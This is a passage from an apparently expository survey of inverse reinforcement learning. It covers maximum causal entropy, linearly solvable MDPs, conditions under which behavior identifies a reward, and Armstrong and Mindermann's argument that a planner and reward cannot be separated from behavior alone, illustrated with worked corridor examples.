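The group returned to random dynamics a year later in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2009), which extended the method to such dynamics and reported preliminary experiments on how people use their time. The lasting solution came in 2010 and required a different measure of entropy.

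### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, started from what the agent knows when it acts. An observer who learns that a driver had the bad outcome can infer that the driver took the shortcut, but the driver did not know the outcome when choosing. Causal entropy therefore measures the uncertainty of each action given only the states and actions up to that point:

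H(A‖S) = Σ_t H(A_t | S_1, …, S_t, A_1, …, A_(t−1)).

Maximizing it while matching the features leads to these equations, written here with a discount factor as in Gleave and Toyer's account:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

These are the soft Bellman equations. In the second line, the logarithm of the summed exponentials is a smooth version of the maximum of Q(s, a), which appears there in the ordinary Bellman equation for an optimal policy. Since the first line averages over random results before taking any exponential, the risk of a bad result counts in full even when a good one is possible. In the example, the long road is worth 1 and the shortcut ½ − 50 = −49.5, so the probability of taking the shortcut falls from a third to about 1 in 10²².

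When each action has only one possible result, the new method gives the same distribution as the 2008 one. On the map with three equal routes of reward r, the fork between routes 1 and 2 has a soft value of r + log 2. The extra log 2 doubles the weight of the road those routes share, so the driver takes that road two thirds of the time and each route one third of the time. The 2007 model uses the same formula for choosing an action but takes the ordinary maximum at the fork, so a second good route adds nothing to the fork's value. Gleave and Toyer explain that the agent behaves as if it were maximizing reward plus a bonus for randomizing, which is log 2 for an even choice between two roads.

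Ziebart and colleagues compared maximum causal entropy with a method that, like the 2008 one, averages over future states. They simulated three agents that pursued or avoided one another on a 4 by 4 grid, and tried six combinations of abilities and preferences. Maximum causal entropy consistently predicted the agents' next actions better. They explained that in the older model an agent can in effect choose the result of its action, with a penalty of only the negative logarithm of that result's probability. In the shortcut example, the driver's penalty for a safe arrival is log 2.

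They also trained controllers for a simulated helicopter on five noisy attempts to hover. No cost function made these attempts optimal, and the controller from maximum margin planning performed poorly. The optimal controller for the maximum causal entropy cost did better than the demonstrations. The guarantee does extend to the optimal controller here, because with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the learned controller is the optimal one plus noise, and removing the noise can't raise the cost.

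Another experiment simulated a mechanic who tests and repairs a car that will not start, and who may want to save the owner money, finish quickly or earn a larger profit. After observing the repairs, the program predicted the mechanic's next actions much better than a model based on how often each action had occurred, even with a tenth of the data. Ziebart and colleagues generated the behavior, so they knew the true weights on money, time and profit. But they reported only how well the program predicted the actions, not whether it would have identified a dishonest mechanic.

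### Computing the 2008 model exactly

Work on the original model continued. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived its formula for random transitions without the 2008 approximation. Let q(ζ) be the product of the starting probability and all the transition probabilities along a path. They looked for the distribution that matches the features and has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from q,

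D(P‖q) = Σ_ζ P(ζ) log(P(ζ)/q(ζ)).

The solution is P(ζ) ∝ q(ζ) exp(θ·f_ζ), the same formula as before. The formula is therefore an exact solution to a different problem, finding the matching distribution closest to the environment's own dynamics.

Snoswell and colleagues also found that the published algorithms only approximate the feature counts of this distribution, which Ziebart confirmed to them. In the shortcut example, the 2008 algorithm first computes that the driver takes the shortcut with probability one third. Its forward pass then applies the true odds of the bad outcome, which therefore occurs on a sixth of trips, while the formula gives it almost no probability. To compute the counts exactly, Snoswell and colleagues multiply a sum over all ways to reach a transition by a sum over all ways to continue from it. They pad short demonstrations with an extra state so that computing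 time grows in proportion to the length of the longest demonstration.

In experiments, the exact algorithm learned rewards better than the approximate ones. But it does not correct the formula's treatment of risk, because under the exact distribution a third of drivers take the shortcut and hardly any of them fail.

### An agent that pays for control

In *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, Dvijotham and Todorov (2010) asked what kind of agent would behave as the 2008 model predicts. Without control, the state changes according to passive dynamics p(s′ | s). The agent can replace these with any transition probabilities π(s′ | s), as long as transitions impossible under p remain impossible. In each state it incurs a state cost q(s) plus a control cost equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from p, which is zero when the agent leaves the passive dynamics unchanged and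 large when it forces a transition that is unlikely under them.

If v(s) is the lowest expected total cost from state s and z(s) = exp(−v(s)), the best behavior is

π(s′ | s) = p(s′ | s) z(s′) / Σ_x p(x | s) z(x).

An observer who knows p can therefore read the ratios between the z's from the behavior. When the process runs forever and the agent minimizes its average cost, the state costs follow from

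exp(−q(s)) ∝ z(s) / Σ_x p(x | s) z(x).

Dvijotham and Todorov conclude that the ambiguity of ordinary MDPs disappears because the policy uniquely determines the costs, up to a constant in the average-cost case. This makes their algorithms much more useful for cognitive and neural science. An agent with equal costs everywhere would follow the passive dynamics, so behavior that differs from those dynamics shows that the costs are not equal everywhere.

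The conclusion depends on knowing the passive dynamics. Suppose an agent in the corridor goes right 60% of the time from state 1, 80% from state 2 and 73% from state 3. The table gives the inferred reward (the negative of the cost) under two assumptions about what the agent would do without control.

| Passive chance of going right from states 1, 2 and 3 | Reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
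| 50%, 50%, 50% | (0.32, 0, 1) |
| 40%, 40%, 50% | (0, 0.15, 1) |

Both rewards explain the behavior perfectly, but state 1 is better than state 2 under only one of them. The ambiguity has moved from the reward to the passive dynamics. An engineer may be able to measure these for a physical system, but it is less clear what a driver or patient would do without any control.

Dvijotham and Todorov showed that the 2008 method recovers the costs of such an agent when the passive dynamics are uniform. For an agent with n possible next states, the control penalty is then log n minus the entropy of its choice, so penalizing control is equivalent to rewarding randomness. The match is exact only if n is the same in every state. On the map with three equal routes, uniform passive dynamics at each junction give route 3 a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, as in the action-level model. Dvijotham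 and Todorov considered uniform dynamics a poor assumption for physical systems, where good control often exploits how a body moves on its own.

They tested their fastest algorithm on grids with obstacles, using demonstrations from an optimal agent in an ordinary MDP. The learned policy's cost was 6% higher than the optimal policy's on the smallest grid and 0.3% higher on the largest. The inferred values were close to the true ones, while those from the 2000 program were quite different. The maximum entropy method gave the same result but took about 20 times as long, because it has to solve a planning problem at each step, whereas the new algorithm fits the values directly. The test was fair in that the demonstrator was not subject to the control cost the model assumes, but the researchers note that such close agreement is not guaranteed elsewhere.

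### A cautious learner or a noisy demonstrator

Maximum entropy can be a rule for the learner. Several distributions fit the feature counts, and the learner picks the one that can't turn out too badly. Suppose a forecaster's loss is the average of −log P(ζ) over the paths that actually occur. If the true distribution P̃ matches the counts, the loss of the maximum entropy forecast is

−Σ_ζ P̃(ζ) log P(ζ) = log Z(θ) − θ·f̃.

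Only the average counts appear on the right, so the loss is the same for every P̃ that matches them. In the ten-run example, it is 1.11 no matter how the demonstrator divides its time between the two middle paths. A forecast of 20% for "right, left" and 10% for "left, right" would have a loss of 1.23 if the demonstrator sometimes took "left, right" but never "right, left", with the average counts unchanged. Every forecast other than the maximum entropy one has a worst-case loss above 1.11. Ziebart and colleagues proved in 2010 that maximum causal entropy has the same worst-case guarantee when the environment is random and reveals its states one at a time.

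This argument doesn't require the demonstrator to have a reward. *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2013) treats the principle as a method of robust estimation and uses it to estimate an unknown process. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013), in *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, present it as a way to estimate an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. In this argument, the weights θ are only multipliers that enforce the constraints. The 2010 paper recommends interpreting utilities as "potentials for inferring a probability distribution over decisions". Gleave and Toyer consider it "(somewhat) justified" to call θ reward weights, because the soft Bellman equations resemble the ordinary ones.

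Alternatively, the formula can describe how the demonstrator errs, as the Boltzmann formula did for Ramachandran and Amir. Gleave and Toyer take this view when they write that the entropy bonus lets the method treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes, which they consider important for modeling humans. The 2010 paper also takes this view when it mentions uncovering the motives of negotiating parties. Fitting this model by maximum likelihood uses the same algorithm as the cautious forecast and gives the same θ and probabilities.

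More evidence affects the two interpretations differently. Suppose the observer sees a hundred runs in the corridor instead of ten, in the same proportions, so that the demonstrator goes right and then left thirty times and never left and then right. The feature averages do not change, so the forecast for each of these paths is still 15%. This is still correct as a cautious forecast from the averages alone, though the analyst might add a feature for the order of moves. But it is almost certainly false as a description of the demonstrator, because if the two paths were equally likely, all thirty runs would follow the same path less than once in a hundred million times.

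They also differ in what they imply about the reward. Only the distribution over paths is non-committal, although Snoswell and colleagues describe the method as finding the "most non-committal" reward consistent with the demonstrations. The reward the method returns for the corridor, (0, 0.41, 1.39), ranks state 2 above state 1. With this reward, the model predicts a 60% probability that the agent will be in state 2 after two moves from state 1 in the corridor with a wall. The worst-case guarantee does not cover this prediction, because the observer has no feature counts from that corridor. Anyone who relies on the prediction assumes that θ is the demonstrator's reward and that the demonstrator errs as the formula describes.

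## After 2010: what behavior can reveal if the demonstrator model is right

Most algorithms of the 2000s returned one reward without describing the others that fit the demonstrations. Later theorists assumed that the analyst knows the demonstrator's whole policy and has the right model of how it chooses, and they worked out exactly which rewards are consistent with that policy. If the demonstrator follows the soft Bellman equations of maximum causal entropy, its policy determines the reward except for one unknown number per state. Further assumptions or evidence can reduce these unknowns to a single constant.

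### One unknown number for each state

A demonstrator that follows these equations is soft-optimal. Its temperature τ sets how random its choices are. As τ approaches zero, it almost always picks the best action. With the temperature written out, the equations are

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = τ log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ).

Taking the logarithm of the last line gives τ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Replacing Q by the first line and rearranging gives

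r(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

An analyst who watches for long enough can estimate the policy and the transition probabilities, but never observes V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that V can be any function of the state. If we choose any numbers V(s) and define the reward by the formula, then Q(s, a) equals τ log π(a | s) + V(s). Because the probabilities in each state sum to 1, the second equation returns the chosen V. The soft Bellman equations have only one solution, so V is the value function for this reward, and π is the soft-optimal policy.

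Cao and colleagues also count the unknowns. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy gives n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknowns. The three-state corridor has six rewards and three independent observed probabilities, so three unknowns remain.

The terms V(s) − γE[V(s′)] have the form of potential shaping, so soft-optimal behavior determines the reward up to shaping. Skalse and colleagues proved that the Boltzmann model of 2007 leaves the same ambiguity, although it predicts different behavior from the soft-optimal model.

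An optimal demonstrator reveals less. Skalse and colleagues describe the rewards that fit its behavior in a way that amounts to

r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − g(s, a),

where V is again free and g is zero for the optimal actions and positive for all others. Optimal behavior shows only which actions have a g of zero. In the soft-optimal case g(s, a) is −τ log π(a | s), so the analyst can read its size from the frequency of each action.

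### Rewards on states in the corridor

Now suppose that the demonstrator's reward depends on the state alone, as in most of the earlier corridor examples, and that τ is 1. In each state the reward is the same for both actions, so the log odds of going right depend only on where the two actions lead:

state 1: log odds = ½(V(2) − V(1))

state 2: log odds = ½(V(3) − V(1))

state 3: log odds = ½(V(3) − V(2)).

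These equations give the differences between the values, and the formula for r then gives the rewards up to a constant. The table shows two demonstrators, with the constant chosen to make the lowest reward zero.

| Chance of going right from states 1, 2 and 3 | Reward (r₁, r₂, r₃) | Better of states 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 75%, 67% | (0, 0.34, 1.61) | State 2 |
| 55%, 79%, 75% | (0.34, 0, 2.15) | State 1 |

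An optimal agent with either reward would always go right, so its behavior could not show which of the two rewards it had. A soft-optimal agent's choices reveal which one it has without the wall that was meant to distinguish them.

Behavior can also show that the model is wrong. The model requires the first and third log odds to add up to the second, so the first odds times the third must equal the second. The first demonstrator meets this requirement, since 1.5 × 2 = 3. A demonstrator that goes right 60% of the time from every state has odds of 1.5 everywhere, and 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25, so no reward on states can explain its behavior at any temperature. Cao and colleagues state the general version of this test, and a separate condition for the answer to be unique. When each action has only one possible result, the condition is that all the states must be connected through pairs that the agent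 can choose between in a single step. The corridor meets this condition, because state 1 offers a choice between 1 and 2, and state 2 offers a choice between 1 and 3. The chessboard on which every move changes color does not meet it, because no square offers a choice between black and white.

An analyst who doesn't know τ can't determine the scale of the rewards but can still determine everything else about them, as with α in the Bayesian model. The discount factor matters more, because the inferred preference between states 1 and 2 depends on the value the analyst assumes. If the first demonstrator had a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the same percentages would give the reward (0.02, 0, 0.65), which makes state 1 slightly better than state 2. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, treat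 the discount factor as known and note that identifying it from choices requires further assumptions or other information.

### The same model in economics

Economists had reached the main result earlier in work on dynamic discrete choice, which studies people who make repeated decisions with lasting consequences, such as a manager deciding when to replace a bus engine. Behavior alone does not determine the reward in these models, but an analyst who also knows the reward of one anchor action in every state can recover the rest. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits this classical identification result to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who published it in 2002.

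In the economists' version, the person makes no mistakes. At each step, every action has an extra payoff ε(a) that the person sees but the analyst doesn't. For example, the manager may know that a mechanic is free that day. The person picks the action with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a). If the extra payoffs are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the person picks action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), which is the soft-optimal rule with τ = 1. Kang proves that when the extra payoffs have mean zero, the two models have the same value function and policy, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them.

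The models still imply different things about the demonstrator. When the first demonstrator in the table goes left from state 1, which it does 40% of the time, an analyst who treats the randomness as error will conclude that it should have gone right, while an economist will conclude that it had a reason to go left at that moment. Forcing it to go right every time would help it under the first interpretation but would sometimes make things worse for it under the second. The estimated reward is the same in both cases, so identifying the reward does not settle what the demonstrator wants at a given moment.

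### Filling in the missing numbers

If rewards can depend on the action, an analyst who wants a single reward must make an assumption that determines V. One way is to choose an anchor action, whose reward is assumed to be known, and use the formula for r to solve for V. For example, the analyst might assume that going left always has a reward of zero. For the first demonstrator in the table, state 1 then requires 0 = log 0.4 + V(1) − ½V(1), which gives V(1) = 1.83. The other values of V can then be calculated one after another.

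| Assumption | Reward for going left from states 1, 2 and 3 | Reward for going right from states 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Going left is worth 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.17, 0.89, 0.72 |
| Going right is worth 0 | −0.49, −1.12, −0.63 | 0, 0, 0 |
| V is 0 in every state | −0.92, −1.39, −1.10 | −0.51, −0.29, −0.41 |
| Rewards depend on the state | 0, 0.34, 1.61 | 0, 0.34, 1.61 |

All four rewards produce the same choices. The first describes an agent that enjoys going right, the second an agent that dislikes going left, and the last an agent that wants to be in state 3. An anchor is easiest to defend where one option really does nothing. van der Laan and colleagues mention that an outside option may reasonably have an immediate reward of zero. They also generalize the method to let the analyst instead fix the average reward in each state under some reference policy.

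The reward in the third row is the logarithm of the policy. Because V is zero everywhere, this reward describes an agent that ignores the future. Van der Laan and colleagues show that it still gives the correct difference in value between any two policies in the same environment. This follows from the cancellation in the shaping proof, which shifts the value of every policy by the same amount. From state 1, always going right is worth −0.86 under the third reward and always going left is worth −1.83, a difference of 0.98. Under the last reward, the values are 0.98 and 0, so the difference is the same. An analyst who only wants to compare policies in this corridor therefore doesn't need to assume anything about V.

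With the wall in place, the assumption again affects the predicted behavior. For the second demonstrator in the earlier table, an optimal agent behind the wall would stay in state 1 under the reward on states. If the reward is instead the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy, the agent would go to state 2 and keep pushing against the wall, because going right from state 2 has the smallest penalty of any action still available.

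Cao and colleagues suggest that many maximum entropy methods tacitly assume a demonstrator that ignores the future. They read the 2008 path formula as making an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. That reading is not generally correct when each action has only one possible result. In the earlier example with two moves, the rewards were on states, so both moves from state 1 had the same immediate reward. A demonstrator that ignored the future would have gone right from state 1 half the time, but the 2008 model gave 75%.

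### Evidence from a second agent or environment

More evidence can replace the assumption about V. A choice reflects both the immediate reward and the value of the next state, so the evidence must come from something that changes one without changing the other.

The simplest case is a second agent with the same reward and a discount factor of zero. In the corridor, this agent's log odds of going right equal the immediate reward for going right minus the immediate reward for going left. Subtracting these log odds from the first agent's leaves only the effect of the future, which gives the differences in V and then the reward, up to a constant. More generally, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that any two different discount factors are enough in exactly those environments, including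 the corridor, where a single agent would reveal a reward that depends on the state alone.

Cao and colleagues tested this on a random MDP with 10 states and 5 actions, starting the search from six random points. From one policy with a discount factor of 0.95, they recovered rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but differed from the true reward and from each other. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the reward errors were about ten times smaller. The method had the exact policies and transition probabilities, so the errors with one policy came from ambiguity, not a lack of data.

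A second environment can also resolve the ambiguity, but not every change is enough. Suppose rewards may depend on the action, and the observer sees soft-optimal behavior in the corridor both with and without the wall between states 2 and 3. The wall only changes whether the agent ends up in state 2 or state 3, so any V that gives these states the same value adds the same shaping terms in both corridors. One unknown therefore remains besides the constant. Swapping the controls, so that the left action moves the agent to the right, removes this unknown. An agent that wants to be in state 3 would now tend to press left, whereas one that dislikes pressing left would not.

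Rolland and colleagues turned this into a test that a computer can run in advance. For each action a, the test places the matrix I − γ₁P_a for the first environment beside I − γ₂P_a for the second, then stacks the results for all actions into one matrix. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix, its number of linearly independent columns, is 2n − 1. The corridor requires a rank of 5; the wall gives 4 and the swapped controls give 5. In 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states each, the rank was always the required 35. Random environments are an easy case, though, because nearly every action leads to a different mix of states.

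Rolland and colleagues also found that if part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does, no number of agents is enough to identify the reward. For example, a farmer who enjoys sunshine and one who is indifferent to it will plant the same crops if sunshine affects their harvests in the same way, because neither can control the weather. For the same reason, this ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of what a farmer will do anywhere the farmer can't control the weather.

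In one of their tests, an agent crosses a grid while a randomly changing wind pushes it one step at a time. The reward stayed ambiguous however many agents they observed. But after four agents, each with a different distribution of winds, every reward that fit the observed behavior also gave the optimal policy under new winds. Another test used a standard model of a firm that invests under random shocks to its productivity, with 400 states. Full identification would have required a rank of 799, but the rank was only 552. The weights became exactly identifiable when the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment. This assumption replaced hundreds of further equations, so the result depends on whether those three features are the right ones.

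### Environments that the analyst designs

An analyst who can build any environment needs only a few to infer the reward, even if the demonstrator is optimal and its choices don't show how strongly it prefers one option to another. Amin and Singh proved this for rewards on states. Their method begins with a knockout tournament that pairs up the states and lets the demonstrator either stay in its current state or switch to the other one in the pair. The demonstrator likes the state it chooses at least as much as the other. All pairs can share a single experiment, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar tournament finds the worst.

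The method then compares every other state with these two. In state s, the agent can stay for good or accept a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If it stays, the reward of s is at least α times the lowest reward plus (1 − α) times the highest. The next experiment adjusts α to halve the range of possible values for that reward again. Suppose the demonstrator's reward in the corridor is (0.4, 0, 1). In state 1 it accepts a 50% chance of state 3 but refuses chances of 25% and 37.5%, so after three experiments r₁ lies between 0.375 and 0.5. The number of experiments grows with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 experiments are enough.

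An optimal agent with zero reward can act like any other agent, so even with unlimited experiments, no method can always recognize the zero reward without sometimes reporting it for an agent that has a goal. By contrast, a soft-optimal agent with zero reward chooses all actions equally often, so the analyst can recognize the zero reward if rewards depend on states and the environment meets the condition for uniqueness.

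Real experimenters can't send a mouse from one corner of a maze to the opposite one in a single step. For such cases, Amin and Singh keep the set of rewards that fit every experiment so far and try to shrink its volume. At each step, their algorithm picks the environment whose least informative outcome would remove the most volume. An experiment's gain can only fall as others accumulate, so this greedy choice needs at most a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible plan.

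They tested this idea on 10 by 10 mazes with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. With a single maze, they tried many combinations of walls and penalties in the linear program of 2000. Even with the best combination, the largest error in any square's reward averaged more than 5. Because they knew the true rewards, this is direct evidence that the earlier heuristics can miss the demonstrator's reward by a wide margin, at least when several weak preferences accompany a strong one.

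### Behavior before a deadline

A known deadline can also provide the evidence that a second, less patient agent would. Suppose the agent in the corridor knows when its last move is and gets nothing afterwards. On that move it has no future rewards to consider, so its log odds show the difference in immediate reward between right and left. One move earlier, its log odds also include the value of having one more move from each state. The change in log odds between the two moves gives the differences in those values, which determine the reward up to a constant.

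*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) works out when behavior identifies the reward if actions have deterministic results. Weak identification recovers the agent's preferences between whole paths from the same start. Strong identification recovers the reward of every action in every state, up to one constant. Weak identification always holds in this setting because the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Strong identification also requires paths varied enough to separate the rewards of individual steps. If every state-action pair can lead to every other, this means that the lengths of all round trips must have no common divisor above 1. A single state where the agent can stay put is then enough, because staying there is a round trip of one step.

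A commuter who must alternate between home and work fails the test, because every round trip takes an even number of steps. Adding 1 to the reward for each step at home and subtracting 1/γ from the reward for each step at work changes the total discounted reward by the same amount for every path from a given start, so the commuter's choices cannot reveal the change.

Kim and colleagues also show that even weak identification can fail when outcomes are random. If every action is equally likely to lead to any state, an agent that values one state 10 more than the others acts the same as one that values all states equally. Cao and colleagues later extended the result on deadlines to random transitions, under conditions that exclude such cases.

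Kim and colleagues recommend that a neuroscientist studying mice use a maze where the mouse can remain still. But their theorem also assumes that the mouse knows how many steps it has left. A mouse that doesn't know when the session will end has no reason to change its behavior as the end approaches, so the analyst again has one unknown per state.

### Does the remaining ambiguity matter?

Econometricians use partial identification to describe every answer the data allow, instead of adding assumptions until one remains. Skalse and colleagues brought this approach to reward learning. They treat a source of data as a function f that turns the true reward into observations, and an application as a function g that turns a reward into whatever the user needs, such as a policy. The data are sufficient for the application if any two rewards with the same value of f also have the same value of g,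 because the user can then pick any reward that fits the data.

The table applies this test to soft-optimal behavior in the corridor, with known τ and rewards that may depend on the action.

| Use of the reward | Do the rewards that fit give different answers? |
|---|---|
| Find the best policy for the same corridor | No |
| Compare two policies in the same corridor | No |
| Calculate the value of one policy | Yes |
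| Predict behavior after the wall goes up | Yes |
| Decide whether the agent seeks state 3 or dislikes going left | Yes |

The first two uses belong to apprenticeship learning and the last two to reward learning. An analyst can therefore tell whether the ambiguity matters before collecting data.

The same test can rank different kinds of data. Skalse and colleagues found that the paths of an optimal agent leave more ambiguity than almost any other source they considered. Comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two pieces of behavior, can reveal much more. If the person errs at random according to a Boltzmann rule and may compare pieces of any length, the comparisons determine the reward of every possible step exactly. Comparisons without errors show only the order of the options, whereas the rate of Boltzmann errors also shows how far apart the options are. As with soft-optimal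 choices, this extra information comes from the assumed form of the errors, and Skalse and colleagues point out that human data rarely have exactly this form.

### Rewards for outcomes and new dynamics

So far the reward has depended on the state or on the state and the action. If it can also depend on the next state, an observer in one environment learns only its average over the possible results of each action. Suppose a driver takes a road that is equally likely to be dry or muddy. A reward of 1 in both cases has the same average as a reward of 11 for dry and −9 for muddy, so the two rewards lead to the same behavior. If new drainage makes the road dry 90% of the time, the first reward still averages 1, but the second averages 9. If a blocked drain makes the road muddy 90% of the time, the second averages −7.

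Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever an action's transition probabilities differ even slightly between the old environment and the new one, then for any average value one chooses, some reward fits the old behavior perfectly and gives the action that value in the new environment. They conclude that for rewards of this kind, no amount of behavior from one environment can guarantee good results in another with different dynamics.

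This result limits the theorems on pairs of environments. Cao and colleagues note that rewards on states and actions are general enough for any fixed environment, since a reward that also depends on the next state can be averaged over it. But if the demonstrator cares about the mud itself, the averaged reward changes with the drainage, and the two environments no longer share a reward in the sense the theorems require. Defining rewards on states avoids this problem if the state records whether the road was muddy.

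### From exact policies to finite data

The theorems assume that the analyst knows the policy exactly. With real data, the set of rewards that fit is uncertain. The two demonstrators in the corridor went right from state 1 in 60% and 55% of cases, and after 100 observations the standard error of such a percentage is about 5 points. Suppose the analyst knows that the first demonstrator goes right from state 2 in 75% of cases, and allows two standard errors on either side of the estimate for state 1. The difference r₂ − r₁ could then be anywhere from about −0.7 to 1.5, so its sign is unknown. With 1,000 observations, the range is about 0 to 0.7. Data from state 3 would narrow it somewhat. Reporting the range shows how precisely the data determine the difference, whereas a single best estimate of 0.34 would be the same for 100 observations as for 1,000.

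Some environments magnify such errors. In the corridor, differences in value equal the log odds divided by the discount factor, so a discount factor of 0.1 multiplies every error in the log odds by ten. A demonstrator that hardly cares about the future gives little information about where it wants to be. Cao and colleagues note that two environments that are almost alike may determine the reward in theory but give unstable estimates in practice. Rolland and colleagues add a safety margin to their rank test for cases where the transition probabilities are estimated. They show that keeping the error in these probabilities to at most ε requires a number of samples proportional to 1/ε².

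States that the demonstrator seldom visits cause a similar problem. A soft-optimal agent sometimes tries every action, so it eventually visits every state it can reach. Skalse and colleagues show that only the rewards of unreachable steps are then completely unconstrained. But a state the agent enters once in a million steps will be missing from most data sets, and the analyst learns no more about it than about one the agent can't reach.

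van der Laan and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the probability of every action and the density of every state stay above some positive minimum. Under this and some further conditions, they construct estimates whose errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observed runs, with valid confidence intervals. This holds even if flexible machine-learning methods estimate the policy and the transitions. Their targets include the value of a policy that nobody has tried and the value the demonstrator would obtain if some of its actions were no longer available. Where the answer depends on V, they first fix the reward with a normalization. The confidence interval then covers the error from limited data, but not the possibility that the normalization is wrong. If the analyst assumes that going left has a reward of zero and the demonstrator actually dislikes it, more data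 will only make the wrong reward more precise.

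## After 2010: when the demonstrator model is wrong

An analyst who assumes that a demonstrator is soft-optimal can rule out many rewards that would fit an optimal demonstrator, whether or not the assumption is true. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) found that every reward fits the observed behavior if the analyst assumes nothing about how the demonstrator chooses. Other researchers have studied how far an assumed model can depart from the true one before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

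### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann define a planner p as a function that maps a reward R to a policy p(R). The planner therefore contains all of the demonstrator's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the whole policy π knows only that p(R) = π. Any reward can satisfy this equation, because one possible planner returns π for every reward.

In the three-state corridor, a demonstrator that always goes right could have any of these combinations of planner and reward.

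| Planner | Reward | How to help a demonstrator with this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the best policy | (0, 0, 1) | Bring it to state 3 |
| Anti-rational: picks the worst policy | (0, 0, −1) | Keep it out of state 3 |
| Habit: goes right whatever the reward | (0, 0, 0) | Nothing helps or harms it |
| Greedy: picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for going right, 0 for going left | Let it go right |

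The zero reward is again hard to rule out when the demonstrator model is wrong. The Boltzmann model had made it testable by assuming that an indifferent agent chooses at random, so consistent choices were evidence against it. But a demonstrator with a fixed habit can go right a thousand times in a row without any preference, so consistent choices may still be compatible with a zero reward.

More environments don't solve the problem. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define the opposite planner −p as the one that treats each reward as if it were its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Applying the opposite planner to the opposite reward gives

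(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

The two pairs therefore predict the same behavior in every environment, with or without a wall. A simple habit of going right is easier to test, because a demonstrator with that habit would keep pushing against the wall. But an observer can always describe a longer habit that specifies what the demonstrator does in each environment.

This ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to act on the inferred reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy a helper follows, there is a reward that fits the demonstrator's behavior and under which the helper's loss is at least half the largest loss possible under any policy and reward.

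### Why simple explanations are not enough

Preferring the simplest pair that fits the policy does not single out the intended one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. A program for any fitting pair needs only one short extra instruction, which applies the planner to the reward, to output the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. Conversely, a program for the policy needs only a few more instructions to output the habit with zero reward, or the greedy planner with a reward for doing whatever the policy does, so these pairs are about as simple as any fitting pair can be. Adding two minus signs to a program for the intended pair gives the opposite planner with the opposite reward and barely lengthens the program.

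A common simplicity prior halves the probability of a pair for every extra bit in its program. If two pairs predict the same behavior but one needs 20 more bits than the other, the longer one starts out about a million times less probable, and no observation can change that ratio.

The argument depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the intended pair has the shortest program, so the result holds only for languages that can express the operations above briefly. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because following a habit takes no longer than computing the policy. Requiring a simple reward or a simple planner doesn't help either, because zero is the simplest reward and the greedy planner is also very simple.

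Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair is much more complex than these degenerate ones. They argue that a realistic planner would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behavior differently, so choosing among their judgments would add information that the policy doesn't contain. The conjecture is plausible, but nobody has written down the intended pair, so its complexity can't be measured. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity still can't distinguish a reward from its negative.

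### What could settle the question

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. People can't learn these assumptions from observation alone. For example, most people assume that someone who fails to reach a goal didn't want to fail.

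A weak assumption of this kind rules out the strangest pairs. If the demonstrator tends to choose better actions more often than worse ones, it has neither an anti-rational planner nor a fixed habit that ignores the reward. The Boltzmann model includes this assumption whenever α is positive. The assumption does not settle subtler cases, such as whether the driver who goes the longer way around the pond has a reason or only a habit, because the driver may make sensible choices most of the time either way.

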